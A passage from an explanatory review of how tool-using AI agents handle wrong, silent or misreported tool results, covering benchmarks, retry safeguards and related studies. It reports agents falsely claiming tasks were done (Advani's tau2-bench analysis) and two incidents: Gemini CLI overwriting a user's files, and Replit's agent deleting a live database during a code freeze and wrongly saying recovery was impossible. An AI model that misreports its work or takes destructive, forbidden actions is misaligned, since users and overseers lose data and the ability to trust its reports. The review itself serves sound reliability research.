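An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model would probably expect, such as an unfamiliar share price. The values are made up, but the benchmark treats them as correct, and the agent is supposed to report them. Another 250 tasks need no tool.

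In the main comparison, 17 of the 19 models called the tool but failed to use its value in 0.67% to 5.48% of tasks. The other two, both older models from Meta, did so more often, Llama 3.1 70B in 11.17% of tasks and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.43%. These are percentages of all tasks, including those in which the model never called the tool. In the runs where it did call the tool, Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result about 38% of the time.

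How readily a model calls tools is different from how readily it accepts their results. The two Llama models also called a tool in 77.73% and 98.39% of the tasks that didn't need one, far more often than any other model. Among the other 17 models, failing to call a needed tool was much more common than ignoring its result, and occurred in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks.

Models also ignored tool results more often in finance than in cybersecurity, with median rates across the 17 models of 12.24% and 0.68%. Soni suggests that models have learned plausible values for share prices and company valuations, which compete with the value the tool returns. The rates by field may be too high because they come from an automatic check that can miss a correct answer in different wording. They may also reflect the particular values chosen for each field.

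### Too much trust and too little

An agent may be unable to tell a test in which the tool is wrong from one in which the tool is right. In both, the tool returns a believable value that contradicts the model's memory, and nothing in the result shows which is correct. An agent that becomes more sceptical of all tool results will therefore reject more correct values as well as more wrong ones.

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 conflicts between a tool and its own memory. The tool is right in 900 of them and the model's memory in the other 100. The table compares four invented agents:

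| How often the agent follows the tool | Wrong values adopted | Correct values ignored | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90% of the time, whoever is right | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 60% of the time, whoever is right | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| 95% when the tool is right, 40% when it is wrong | 40 | 45 | 85 |

The second and third agents do worse than one that always obeys the tool because they are sceptical of tool results in general. The fourth does best because it can partly tell the two situations apart. The totals treat both errors as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If adopting a wrong drug dose were far worse than ignoring a correct one, the third agent might be preferable to the first.

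To tell the situations apart, an agent has to consider how reliable its own memory is on the question. The formula for two tools applies here too, with the model's memory as the second source. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, and consider only the conflicts in which either the tool or the model is right. If the model remembers current share prices correctly half the time, the tool is right in 99% of those conflicts. If the model is right 99.9% of the time on questions like which animal first orbited the Earth (Laika), the tool is right in only 9% of them. A model can therefore have good reason to accept a surprising share price from a tool and reject a surprising answer about the first animal in orbit from the same tool.

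In the experiments, "compare" and strong steering reduced the agent's trust in the tool without improving this judgement, so both lowered accuracy when the tool worked. "Verify" largely avoided that loss of accuracy, probably because it sent the agent to look for more evidence instead of asking it to rely more on its memory.

Neither *ToolFailBench* nor the override rate is enough to show good judgement. An agent that copies every tool result would never ignore a surprising value in Soni's tasks, and an agent that always keeps its own answer would have an override rate of zero. Yang and colleagues guard against the second problem by also measuring accuracy when the tool results are correct, but they didn't select correct results that were surprising. A fuller test would give the same agent surprising values from one tool, some correct and some wrong, along with evidence that could help it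 tell them apart.

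## Results that misreport what an action did

Some tools take an action, such as sending a message, making a payment or updating a record, and return a report of what happened. An agent that doubts the result of a lookup, such as a stock count, can safely run it again. But if it doubts a report about a payment and calls the payment tool again, it may pay twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) models a tool call as an action, which may change the world from state $S$ to state $S'$, and a response $r$ that the tool returns. The paper calls a tool atomic if $r$ always matches the change from $S$ to $S'$. Many real tools aren't atomic, because a server first changes its database and then sends a reply over a network, and either step can fail without the other.

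| The tool reports | What happened | The likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Nothing changed | The agent tells the user the task is done |
| Success | Only some of the steps took effect | The agent builds on unfinished work |
| Timeout | The change went through | The agent repeats the action |
| Success | The change went through but isn't visible yet | The agent checks, sees the old state and repeats the action |

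The calendar service in Xu and colleagues' tests, which accepted requests with misnamed fields, could produce the first case.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for $240:

1. The agent calls the payment tool.
2. The payment service charges the card.
3. The service sends a confirmation, but the connection drops.
4. After 30 seconds, the harness stops waiting and gives the agent a timeout error.

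If the connection had dropped before the request reached the service, the agent would have received the same error, but the invoice would still be unpaid. A timeout is an explicit failure, but it shows only that no reply arrived in time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the payment went through. If the agent retries, it pays twice with probability $p$. If it gives up, the invoice stays unpaid with probability $1-p$. Giving up can also cause a double payment, because a user who hears that the payment failed may pay by hand. Neither choice is safe unless $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so the agent needs to check recent payments before it decides.

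Even then, some doubt may remain. If the payment isn't on the list, the service may still be processing it, or the list may come from a copy of the database that hasn't caught up. The formula for empty results applies here. If $p$ is 0.5 and the list omits a completed payment one time in ten, the chance that the payment went through is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

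Waiting before reading the list lowers this risk, because it gives the service time to finish and the copy time to update.

Some harnesses retry calls without checking the first result. Dip and colleagues tested an extreme version, blind retry, which sends every call twice and keeps the second result. This can improve answers when a fault is transient, but it also repeats actions. On the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, blind retry repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run across seven open models. SilentGuard, their own system, which repeats a call only if the result fails a check, averaged 0.24. A harness can avoid most of this harm by limiting automatic retries to calls that only read data.

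### Reading the state back

The first standard repair is read-back, in which the agent or the harness reads the state after an action to see whether the change is there. This requires a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For a tool that records an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues use

$$C(S') = [\text{row exists}] \land [\text{row's invoice number} = \text{requested number}] \land [\text{row's amount} = \text{requested amount}]$$

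The sign $\land$ means "and". The check needs all three parts because one that looked only for the row would accept a half-finished record. The check can also return "unknown", and the software should then wait and read again before repeating the action.

Read-back was one of the remedies that helped agents with outdated experience in Xu and colleagues' tests. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) gives similar evidence from agents that make mechanical parts in computer-aided design software. When agents could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of the 120 valid parts they declared finished (18.3%) were wrong. The rates were 4.0% and 4.5% in two setups with verification. Several of the failures concerned one disputed dimension of a bracket, so the exact rates are uncertain.

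Read-back can fail in several ways:

- The read may reach an outdated copy and miss a change that went through.
- The postcondition may be incomplete. The invoice check above would accept a payment record with the right amount and the wrong payee.
- The read may find a different record. Last month's payment of $240 to the same supplier looks much like this month's.
- There may be nothing to read, as with a messaging service that keeps no list of sent messages.

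Someone also has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, because software can't infer it from the API call alone.

When an operation stops halfway, the agent needs to check each step. Suppose an agent is moving $500 between two accounts, and the transfer stops after the withdrawal. Repeating the transfer would withdraw another $500. If the agent reads both balances, it can see that only the deposit is missing, and either complete it or reverse the withdrawal. A single transaction that takes effect completely or not at all is safer still, if the service offers one.

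### Idempotency keys

The second repair is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The harness attaches the same key to the first request and every retry. If the service has already carried out a request with that key, it doesn't carry it out again. In the payment example, the agent could retry safely without knowing whether the first attempt had worked.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the details of the action:

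$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{type of action}, \text{contents}, \text{time period})$$

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. Even a small change to the inputs will usually change the key. If an agent rewords an email before trying again, the new key will differ and the service will send both versions. The same happens if the harness recomputes the key after the time period has changed. Two identical payments that the user wants could also get the same key if they fall in the same period, and the service would make only one. To avoid these errors, the harness can create one key for each intended action and store it until the action is complete.

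The service also has to support keys. Many APIs ignore parameters they don't recognise, so a harness could send a key that the service discards without warning. Even when a key is supported, it only prevents repeats. The agent still needs to read the state back to detect whether the service reported success without changing anything or completed only half of an operation.

### A test of both repairs

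Mansoor and colleagues combined the two repairs in a wrapper around the agent's tools. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits and checks the postcondition. It retries, with the same key, only if the check shows that the action hasn't taken effect.

They tested it in a simulation with Gemini Flash-Lite and two tasks. In the first, the agent creates a customer record, marks the customer as active and sends one welcome message. In the second, it records an invoice. Four faults occurred at random: timeouts after the server had received the request, delayed visibility, partial success, and conflicts with changes by other programs. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level, and no other fault was more likely. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each combination of agent, task and fault level had 25 runs, for 300 in total.

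| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The duplicate columns give the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action that should happen once. The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six settings. Mansoor and colleagues call all six reductions significant, but their own p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual threshold ($p = 0.050$ and $0.062$). The only significant gain in success is for the customer task at the high fault level.

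The success rates also leave out some failures. With the wrapper, every customer run at the high fault level counted as a success, although 20% of those runs contained duplicates. The task's formal success condition checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages.

It isn't clear why any duplicates remained. A read that misses a recent change could make the wrapper retry, but a working key should stop the second attempt from having any effect.

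In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared plain retry with two versions of the wrapper. The agent succeeded in about 58% of runs with plain retry, 80% when the wrapper checked but never retried, and 72% when it checked and then retried if necessary. The duplicate rates were 42%, 20% and 28%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check. The retry may have added nothing, though the difference between the two wrapper versions could be chance. They did not test keys alone.

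The comparison agent was instructed to behave carelessly, so the results may overstate how much the wrapper would help an agent that uses its own judgement. The simulation also covers only two tasks, and the researchers wrote their postconditions by hand.

### When the agent misreports its own action

A user usually learns about an action from the agent's final message, which can be wrong even if every tool reported correctly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the recorded state shows it hasn't.

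Advani analysed 9,876 published runs of agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark compares each run's final state with the required one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani then searched the agents' closing messages for claims of success, such as "has been cancelled", and for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 35.6% of the failed runs and admitted failure in 43.5%, and the rest were unclear. A manual check of 200 classifications confirmed 91.5% of them.

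False successes made up about 6% of all runs, but they accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, compared with only 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated user in telecom tasks could check the state independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only area with such a user and may differ from the others in other ways.

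The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. This figure covers only two agent designs, because the other two always recorded success when they finished. In a typical false success, most of the agent's calls read data and none made the required change.

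These rates don't measure how often agents believe a tool that misreports an action, because nobody injected tool faults into the runs. Many of the false claims presumably came from agents that never made the necessary change or changed the wrong record. Read-back can expose these mistakes too, if the postcondition describes what the user asked for and not just what the agent tried to do.

Other language models did poorly when asked to judge the transcript. Advani tested five judges with several prompts and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones. The best judge scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. Confident wording seems to have misled the judges, since they rated failure as more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely claimed success.

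A simple classifier based on the words in the closing message scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the recorded state.

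### Two incidents from July 2025

Two widely reported incidents show why investigators should separate an agent's explanation from the evidence of what it did. Both became public when the users posted about them.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had permanently deleted his files. He had asked it to move them into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one file.

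An article in the AI Incident Database includes Gupta's analysis of how this happened. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the move command can give the file the folder's intended name instead of moving it into a folder. Each later move then replaces the previous file, so only the last file remains.

The agent later suggested that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently, according to a Mashable report on Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. That was the agent's guess, and the command may instead have returned an error that the agent overlooked. In either case, listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

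In the second incident, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

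The reason for the deletion is much less certain. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked in response to empty queries. A language model generates this kind of explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so it isn't a record of what caused the earlier command. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an empty tool result led to the deletion.

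The agent also appears to have been wrong when it claimed, by Lemkin's account, that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). Masad said that Replit had backups, and The Stack pointed out that the company's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes.

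## Why noticing an error often fails to correct the answer

An agent that receives a silent error can still answer correctly if it notices that the value may be wrong, re-queries the tool or looks elsewhere, and then uses what it finds. If it succeeded at each step 60% of the time, it would correct only about 22% of errors this way (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An agent that notices most errors may therefore still often answer incorrectly. For example, some models received altered results from a code executor, mentioned the conflict in their reasoning, and gave the wrong number anyway.

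### Matched cases from e-commerce

Zhang and colleagues designed RITE to show where agents fail. They took nine workflows, fixed sequences of steps written by people, from a working e-commerce platform. The workflows perform tasks such as recommending products, suggesting video topics and summarising live streams. The researchers ran them on inputs from a second platform's logs and recorded every step.

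In each recording, they chose an intermediate value that later steps used, then wrote a question whose answer depended on it. This gave 167 cases, each with a correct value, a silent error and an explicit failure at the same point. In one illustration, a profile tool should report an interest in local sports, but after an update it reports "blockchain" because one of the user's football videos mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

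Ten models continued from these histories for up to 25 steps. An agent could always repair the error by repeating the original call, which returned the correct result. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| | Correct value | Silent error | Explicit failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 71.6–82.7% | 27.7–40.3% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Noticed a problem | – | 20.8–33.6% | 46.8–59.4% |

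Every model solved more tasks after an explicit failure than after a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 handled silent errors best, but its success rate with them was only 53% of its rate with correct values.

The true success rates may be somewhat higher, because the language model that graded the answers was strict. In a sample of 100 runs, it accepted 69 answers, while most of the human reviewers accepted 89. It applied the same standard to all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates.

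### Few agents repeat the call

RITE counts an error as noticed only if the agent's reasoning points out a related problem and the agent then does something about it, such as consulting another tool. The next table shows how few runs reached each stage after a silent error. The first and last rows are averages of the ten models' rates, and the other two are shares of all 1,575 valid runs.

| Stage | Share of runs |
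|---|---|
| Noticed a problem and acted on it | 24% |
| Called the tool that gave the wrong value again | 9% |
| Got the correct value from that call | 6% |
| Solved the task | 33% |

The largest losses came before the agent had any new evidence. Only 147 runs repeated the call. The tool returned the correct value in 87 of them, and in the other 60 it returned something that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one. In some of those 60 runs, the agent may have changed the arguments, since a call that wasn't in the recordings went to the live tool.

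More runs solved the task than ever received the correct value from a second call, probably because the rest of the history or another tool often contained enough evidence for the right answer. A less likely explanation is that some errors were harmless. For example, reporting an average viewing time of 77 seconds instead of 64 makes no difference if the workflow only checks whether it exceeds 60. However, a language model judged that the wrong value would change the business conclusion in 146 of the 167 cases, and leaving out the other 21 barely altered the results.

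Among runs that noticed a problem, the success rate was still higher with a re-query (0.655) than without one (0.387). Re-querying was not randomly assigned, so some of this difference may be because agents re-queried in easier cases. Among the eight open-weight models, those that re-queried more often tended to keep more of their normal success rate, but the correlation (0.49) could be due to chance.

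### How agents lose the corrected evidence

About a third of the runs that noticed a problem and re-queried still failed. Zhang and colleagues read through failed runs in which the second call had returned usable evidence, and found that agents lost it in three ways:

- **Reasoning overwrite.** The agent uses the new evidence at first, then replaces it with an assumption of its own.
- **Lossy selection.** The agent changes the evidence while choosing from it. One agent had to select one of two topics and merged them instead.
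- **Unsupported synthesis.** The agent uses the corrected value but adds claims that no tool result supports, such as how long a user watched a video.

One run by Qwen3.6-35B shows how an overwrite happens. The agent had to find the last comment in the opening stage of a live stream, and the silent error had shifted the start and end times by 140 seconds. The agent didn't notice the shift, and repeated the call only because a later tool returned a message that the request lacked an identifier. The repeated call happened to return the correct times, and the agent then fetched the right comments, which ended with "OK, OK, OK".

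Next, the agent called a tool that should have marked the stages of the stream, but the tool returned nothing. The agent assumed that an opening lasts ten minutes and chose a much earlier comment. Its answer was wrong even though the correct times were still in its history.

When an agent never questions a wrong value, it may interpret later evidence to fit that value. In one case, an article about stocks in a user's reading history was labeled "Pet/Cat", and GLM-5.2 took the label as a strong sign that the user liked pets. It then looked at the user's short videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It treated the absence of finance videos as support for its view, even though there were no pet videos either. It recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

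### Which errors do the most harm

The type of error made a large difference to the success rate. The table's last column gives the success rate with the silent error as a share of the rate with the correct value.

| What the silent error changed | Noticed | Solved | Share of normal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Neighbouring category | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29.2% |
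| Number moved to a nearby range | 34.2% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Similar wording with another meaning | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% |
| Attribute of the right person or item | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Similar but different item | 25.8% | 50.7% | 60.8% |

Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than any other error, yet they solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks with that error. Category errors were the hardest to notice, perhaps because a category looks wrong only in context. For example, "blockchain" is an ordinary interest, and an agent has to know what the user watches to find it odd. These figures are rough because each error type has only 17 to 40 cases.

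Agents also noticed errors more often near the start of a workflow than in the middle (26.4% against 17.5%), but solved fewer of the tasks with early errors (30.9% against 38.4%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early error stands out more because the history is short, but can do more damage because more steps follow it. The same trend continued for late errors, though there were only 13 such cases.

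### A prompt that makes agents look

Zhang and colleagues then tried a remedy called State Checker, an instruction to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to take an extra step before using one to consider whether it needs verification. They reran about half of the cases with this instruction on Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

All three models noticed more errors and re-queried more often, and GLM-5.2 more than tripled its re-query rate. The success rate rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more tasks than before. The prompt seems to help agents notice errors and re-query, but not use what they find. It could also help less outside the benchmark, where the second call may return the same wrong value.

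### Agents react to error messages

RITE gives an agent a history that it didn't produce, whereas Kraishan studied whether agents noticed faults in 24 tasks that they carried out themselves from the start. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which simulates file systems, share trading, travel bookings and cars, among other things. Each faulted trial contained a single fault: a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter name it had previously accepted, or returned a wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low.

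The three explicit failures need different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it needs a new plan if a tool has disappeared. Yet agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, 91.2% to 91.6%, compared with 58.8% for wrong values. This suggests that agents respond mainly to the presence of an error message.

A language model judged whether an agent had treated a result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there was a fault. It agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials. It could judge only what the agent wrote, so an agent that had doubts but didn't express them counted as not noticing.

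Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with versions from the same families that answer more directly. The table gives the difference in percentage points, where a negative number means the reasoning model scored lower.

| | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | −6.2 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −9.3 |
| Changed its next action | +4.3 | +8.7 | +17.8 | +10.4 |
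| Recovered | −1.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The reasoning models noticed errors less often in all three families, though the difference is clear only for Qwen. They also changed their next action more often, but this is hard to interpret because an agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step of its plan counts as having changed its action. The small difference in recovery could be due to chance.

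Three pairs of models are too few to show whether reasoning helps in general. The models could use only 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments with partial data, agents fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning, but that test compared the same models with and without a reasoning step.

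Overall, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%), but this comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

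### Most warnings would be false alarms

Kraishan's agents also reported problems after 26.8% of the successful calls examined in fault-free trials. This rate excludes real errors from the simulated services, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. Agents correctly acknowledged 90% of those errors.

Such a high false-alarm rate matters because wrong results are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in an experiment. Let $w$ be the share of results that are silently wrong, $d$ the share of those that the agent flags, and $f$ the share of correct results that it flags. The probability that a flagged result really is wrong is

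$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{w\,d}{w\,d + (1-w)\,f}$$

Suppose that 2% of results are wrong and that Kraishan's rates apply. Out of 10,000 results, 200 are wrong and the agent flags about 118 of them. It also flags about 2,626 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 118 of its 2,744 flags, or about 4%, are real. The share grows quickly if errors are more common:

| Share of results that are wrong | Share of flags that are real |
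|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 69% |

If 2% of results are wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8% to about 1.2% for half of the flags to be real. The 95% interval for the 26.8% estimate runs from 17.8% to 36.5%, which would make between 3% and 6% of flags real.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the agent does after a flag. Repeating a lookup often takes little time, so an agent might reasonably re-query after every flag, even though it would repeat more than a quarter of its calls. Withholding every flagged value would be much worse, because the agent would withhold about 22 correct values for each wrong one. If agents' doubts are usually unfounded, that may also help explain why agents learn to ignore them, but none of these experiments tested this.

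### Errors that a retry would fix

Agents recover most easily from transient faults. Zhu and colleagues compared these with persistent faults in ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task has a known set of routes to the answer, and the fault always affects a tool on the route the agent has chosen. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models that had been warned about faulty tools. The two rates for silent errors come from subtracting the published differences.

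| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

When a fault is transient, calling the tool again fixes both explicit failures and silent errors. The 54-point difference in the first column must therefore come mostly from agents that don't see a reason to retry. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks with transient explicit failures, close to its 77% with working tools, but only 27.75% of tasks with transient silent errors.

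When faults persisted, many agents neither found another route nor stopped when they should have, even when the tool reported an error. The rate at which agents did either was already low, so leaving the error unreported could lower it only a little further.

Agents recovered best in tasks where one substitute tool could replace the faulty one. They did worse in simple chains with no alternative and in larger tasks with several connected routes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents waste many calls when errors are silent and persistent. However, their measure assigns every failed run the maximum value, however few calls it made, so part of the result reflects the high failure rate.

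Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success on ordinary tasks but only 4.88 in recovery. Six models from four developers are too few to establish a general law, and they differ in much more than size.

### Whether a check changes the answer

*When Tools Silently Lie* separates an agent's decision to check a result from the answer it finally adopts. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, contains questions about small data tables and alters the tool results but not the tables. In the main GPT test with 118 tasks, altered results lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework.

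When only one result was wrong, agents that checked it usually corrected their answer. The table shows averages across nine combinations of model and framework for runs in which the agent received the altered result.

| What the altered result contained | Checked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A total or rate multiplied by some factor | 21% | 22% |
| The wrong entity in a ranking | 17% | 17% |
| The wrong label on a value | 21% | 21% |
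| An outdated description of the data | 67% | 65% |
| Misleading search results | 44% | 35% |

To count as recovered, an agent had to check the result or point out a problem and then answer correctly. The two columns nearly match, except for search results, so most of the loss occurred before the check. A check also has to examine the right part of the result. In one task, the tool reported the treatment group's correct number as the control group's. Asking whether the number was plausible wouldn't have exposed the mistake, but reading the original rows did.

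Explicitly telling the model to check its answer seemed to add little beyond a second attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of tasks correctly on one attempt and 100% after a second attempt with only the original question. When the second attempt also included the first answer and an instruction to check it, the model was right in 90% of tasks, and adding a checklist of what to expect raised this to 97%. Seeing the first answer may have biased the second attempt. But human graders reviewed 20 of the tasks and gave the verification method 100%, where the automatic scorer had given it 80%, so its disadvantage may come from the scoring.

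Another test used 24 questions about three public tables and varied what the second attempt could see. Some agents started afresh, and others continued from a history that contained the wrong value. Each group had 48 runs:

| Evidence in the second attempt | Correct after starting afresh | Correct after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Wrong wherever it mattered | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

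The wrong value in the history did almost no harm once the agent had correct evidence. However, the conditions were easy, with a fixed first tool call and a simple numerical answer. An agent in a long workflow has many more chances to lose the evidence again.

A further 1,572 runs used tools that could return wrong results repeatedly. In 101 of them, the agent checked and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data. Each of the other 23 runs included at least one unaltered result, but an automatic search found the correct answer in the results of only one run. So in most of the 101 runs, the agent had probably never seen the evidence it needed.

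### One wrong argument

An error can also come from the request, as when an agent asks for the weather in Manchester instead of London and gets accurate data for the wrong city. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how far such a mistake spreads. Software changed one argument in the agent's first call after the agent had written it, so the only clue was in the result. Seven models attempted the same tasks with and without the change, giving 1,085 pairs of runs.

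The error rate rose 22.0 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high in large part because the harness didn't show the models the exact parameters of each tool, so many calls failed even without a fault. In the 376 pairs where the faulted run made at least one call and none was rejected, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%.

Agents solved 516 of the tasks without the change, but failed 286 of these with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In another 48 it left out a required step, in 39 it refused to answer, and in 27 it claimed a result or an action that no successful call supported. The remaining 15 had other errors. Agents rarely repeated the call correctly, even though the result often named the wrong city or patient.

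The conclusion depended on the scoring method. Gurram's main scorer compared each run with the correct calls and values. When measured by a panel of three language models given only a description of the task, the increase on the same pairs was just 2.5 points. A crude text comparison showed a decrease of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can share many words with the expected one.

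Two models appeared unaffected for reasons unrelated to resilience. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no successful tool call in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt. It often wrote a call and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. All seven models are now old, and a better harness would probably change the rates.

### Right answers without an admission

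*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, found much better recovery. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The study took runs in which the agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer relied on, then let the agent continue with unaltered results. It did this in 3,175 runs, using three models and six kinds of alteration.

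Agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of graded runs. In 54.8% of graded runs they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, leaving about 33% in which they also mentioned the problem. Agents often noticed missing or clearly irrelevant evidence but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read well. The model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the conditions, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

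A correct answer without a warning is fine for the user who asked, but it's less useful to whoever maintains the tool, because the fault stays hidden and may mislead the next agent. Since agents can answer correctly without mentioning a fault, a measure of noticing based on what they write can't predict how many answers will be right.

### Why recovery rates differ so much

Agents' success rates when there is no fault differ across the four studies in the table below, so the table gives success with a silent error as a share of that rate. For Gurram's study, it gives the share of previously correct tasks that stayed correct.

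| Study | Share of success kept | Other routes to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 35–53% | Question depends on the wrong value; repeating the call helps |
| Gurram | 45% | Answer requires the correct call |
| *When Tools Silently Lie* | 60–72% | Original table remains available |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | 88% | Later searches are honest |

The percentages for *When Tools Silently Lie* are slightly too favourable, because 14% to 26% of the runs never received an altered result. The differences are still large, and test design probably explains much of them.

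One reason is that the answer can depend heavily on the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that a wrong value would normally lead to a wrong answer. A HotpotQA agent can find the same fact in another article, or may remember it from training, because the questions are about public knowledge, but no model can remember an anonymous shopper's reading history.

Results also depend on the runs a study starts from. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only runs that had already succeeded, so its questions were ones the model could handle. Those runs also contained the agent's own earlier steps, while agents in RITE inherited a record from a workflow they hadn't planned. An agent may find it harder to question a result when it didn't choose the call, though no study here isolated this factor.

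Recovery also depends on how much the agent already knows when it receives the wrong result. In *ToolGate* (2026), models used tools to answer questions about images that stayed in view. When a model's answer before the tool call was correct and the tool was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in only 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that the effect of a tool result depends on the strength of the model's existing answer. A model that revises its answers in response to tools can correct a weak answer, but it can also replace a strong, correct answer with a wrong one.

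## How these failures differ from attacks

Suppose an inventory tool reports 12 lamps in stock when the last one sold yesterday. The tool may have read an old cache, or a rival may have edited the record so that the shop accepts orders it can't fill. The agent receives the number 12 in both cases and can't tell from that result alone which one happened. If the shop adds a check, an old cache keeps failing in the same way, but a rival who learns about the check can look for a way around it.

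Researchers don't always keep the two apart in their terms, and some have used "silent tool poisoning" for tests that involve no attacker.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Security protocols have to work even when an opponent can alter any message. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham compared designing them to programming a computer that gives subtly and maliciously wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They called the more common problem programming Murphy's computer, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will.

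The choice of moment can matter more than the number of errors. In an invented example, an agent calls a tool 1,000 times a year, and 10 of the results are wrong. Ten of the calls lead to payments of $10,000 each, which an error would send astray, and an error in any other call costs $1. If the errors fall at random, the expected yearly loss is

$$10 \times (0.01 \times \$10{,}000 + 0.99 \times \$1) \approx \$1{,}010$$

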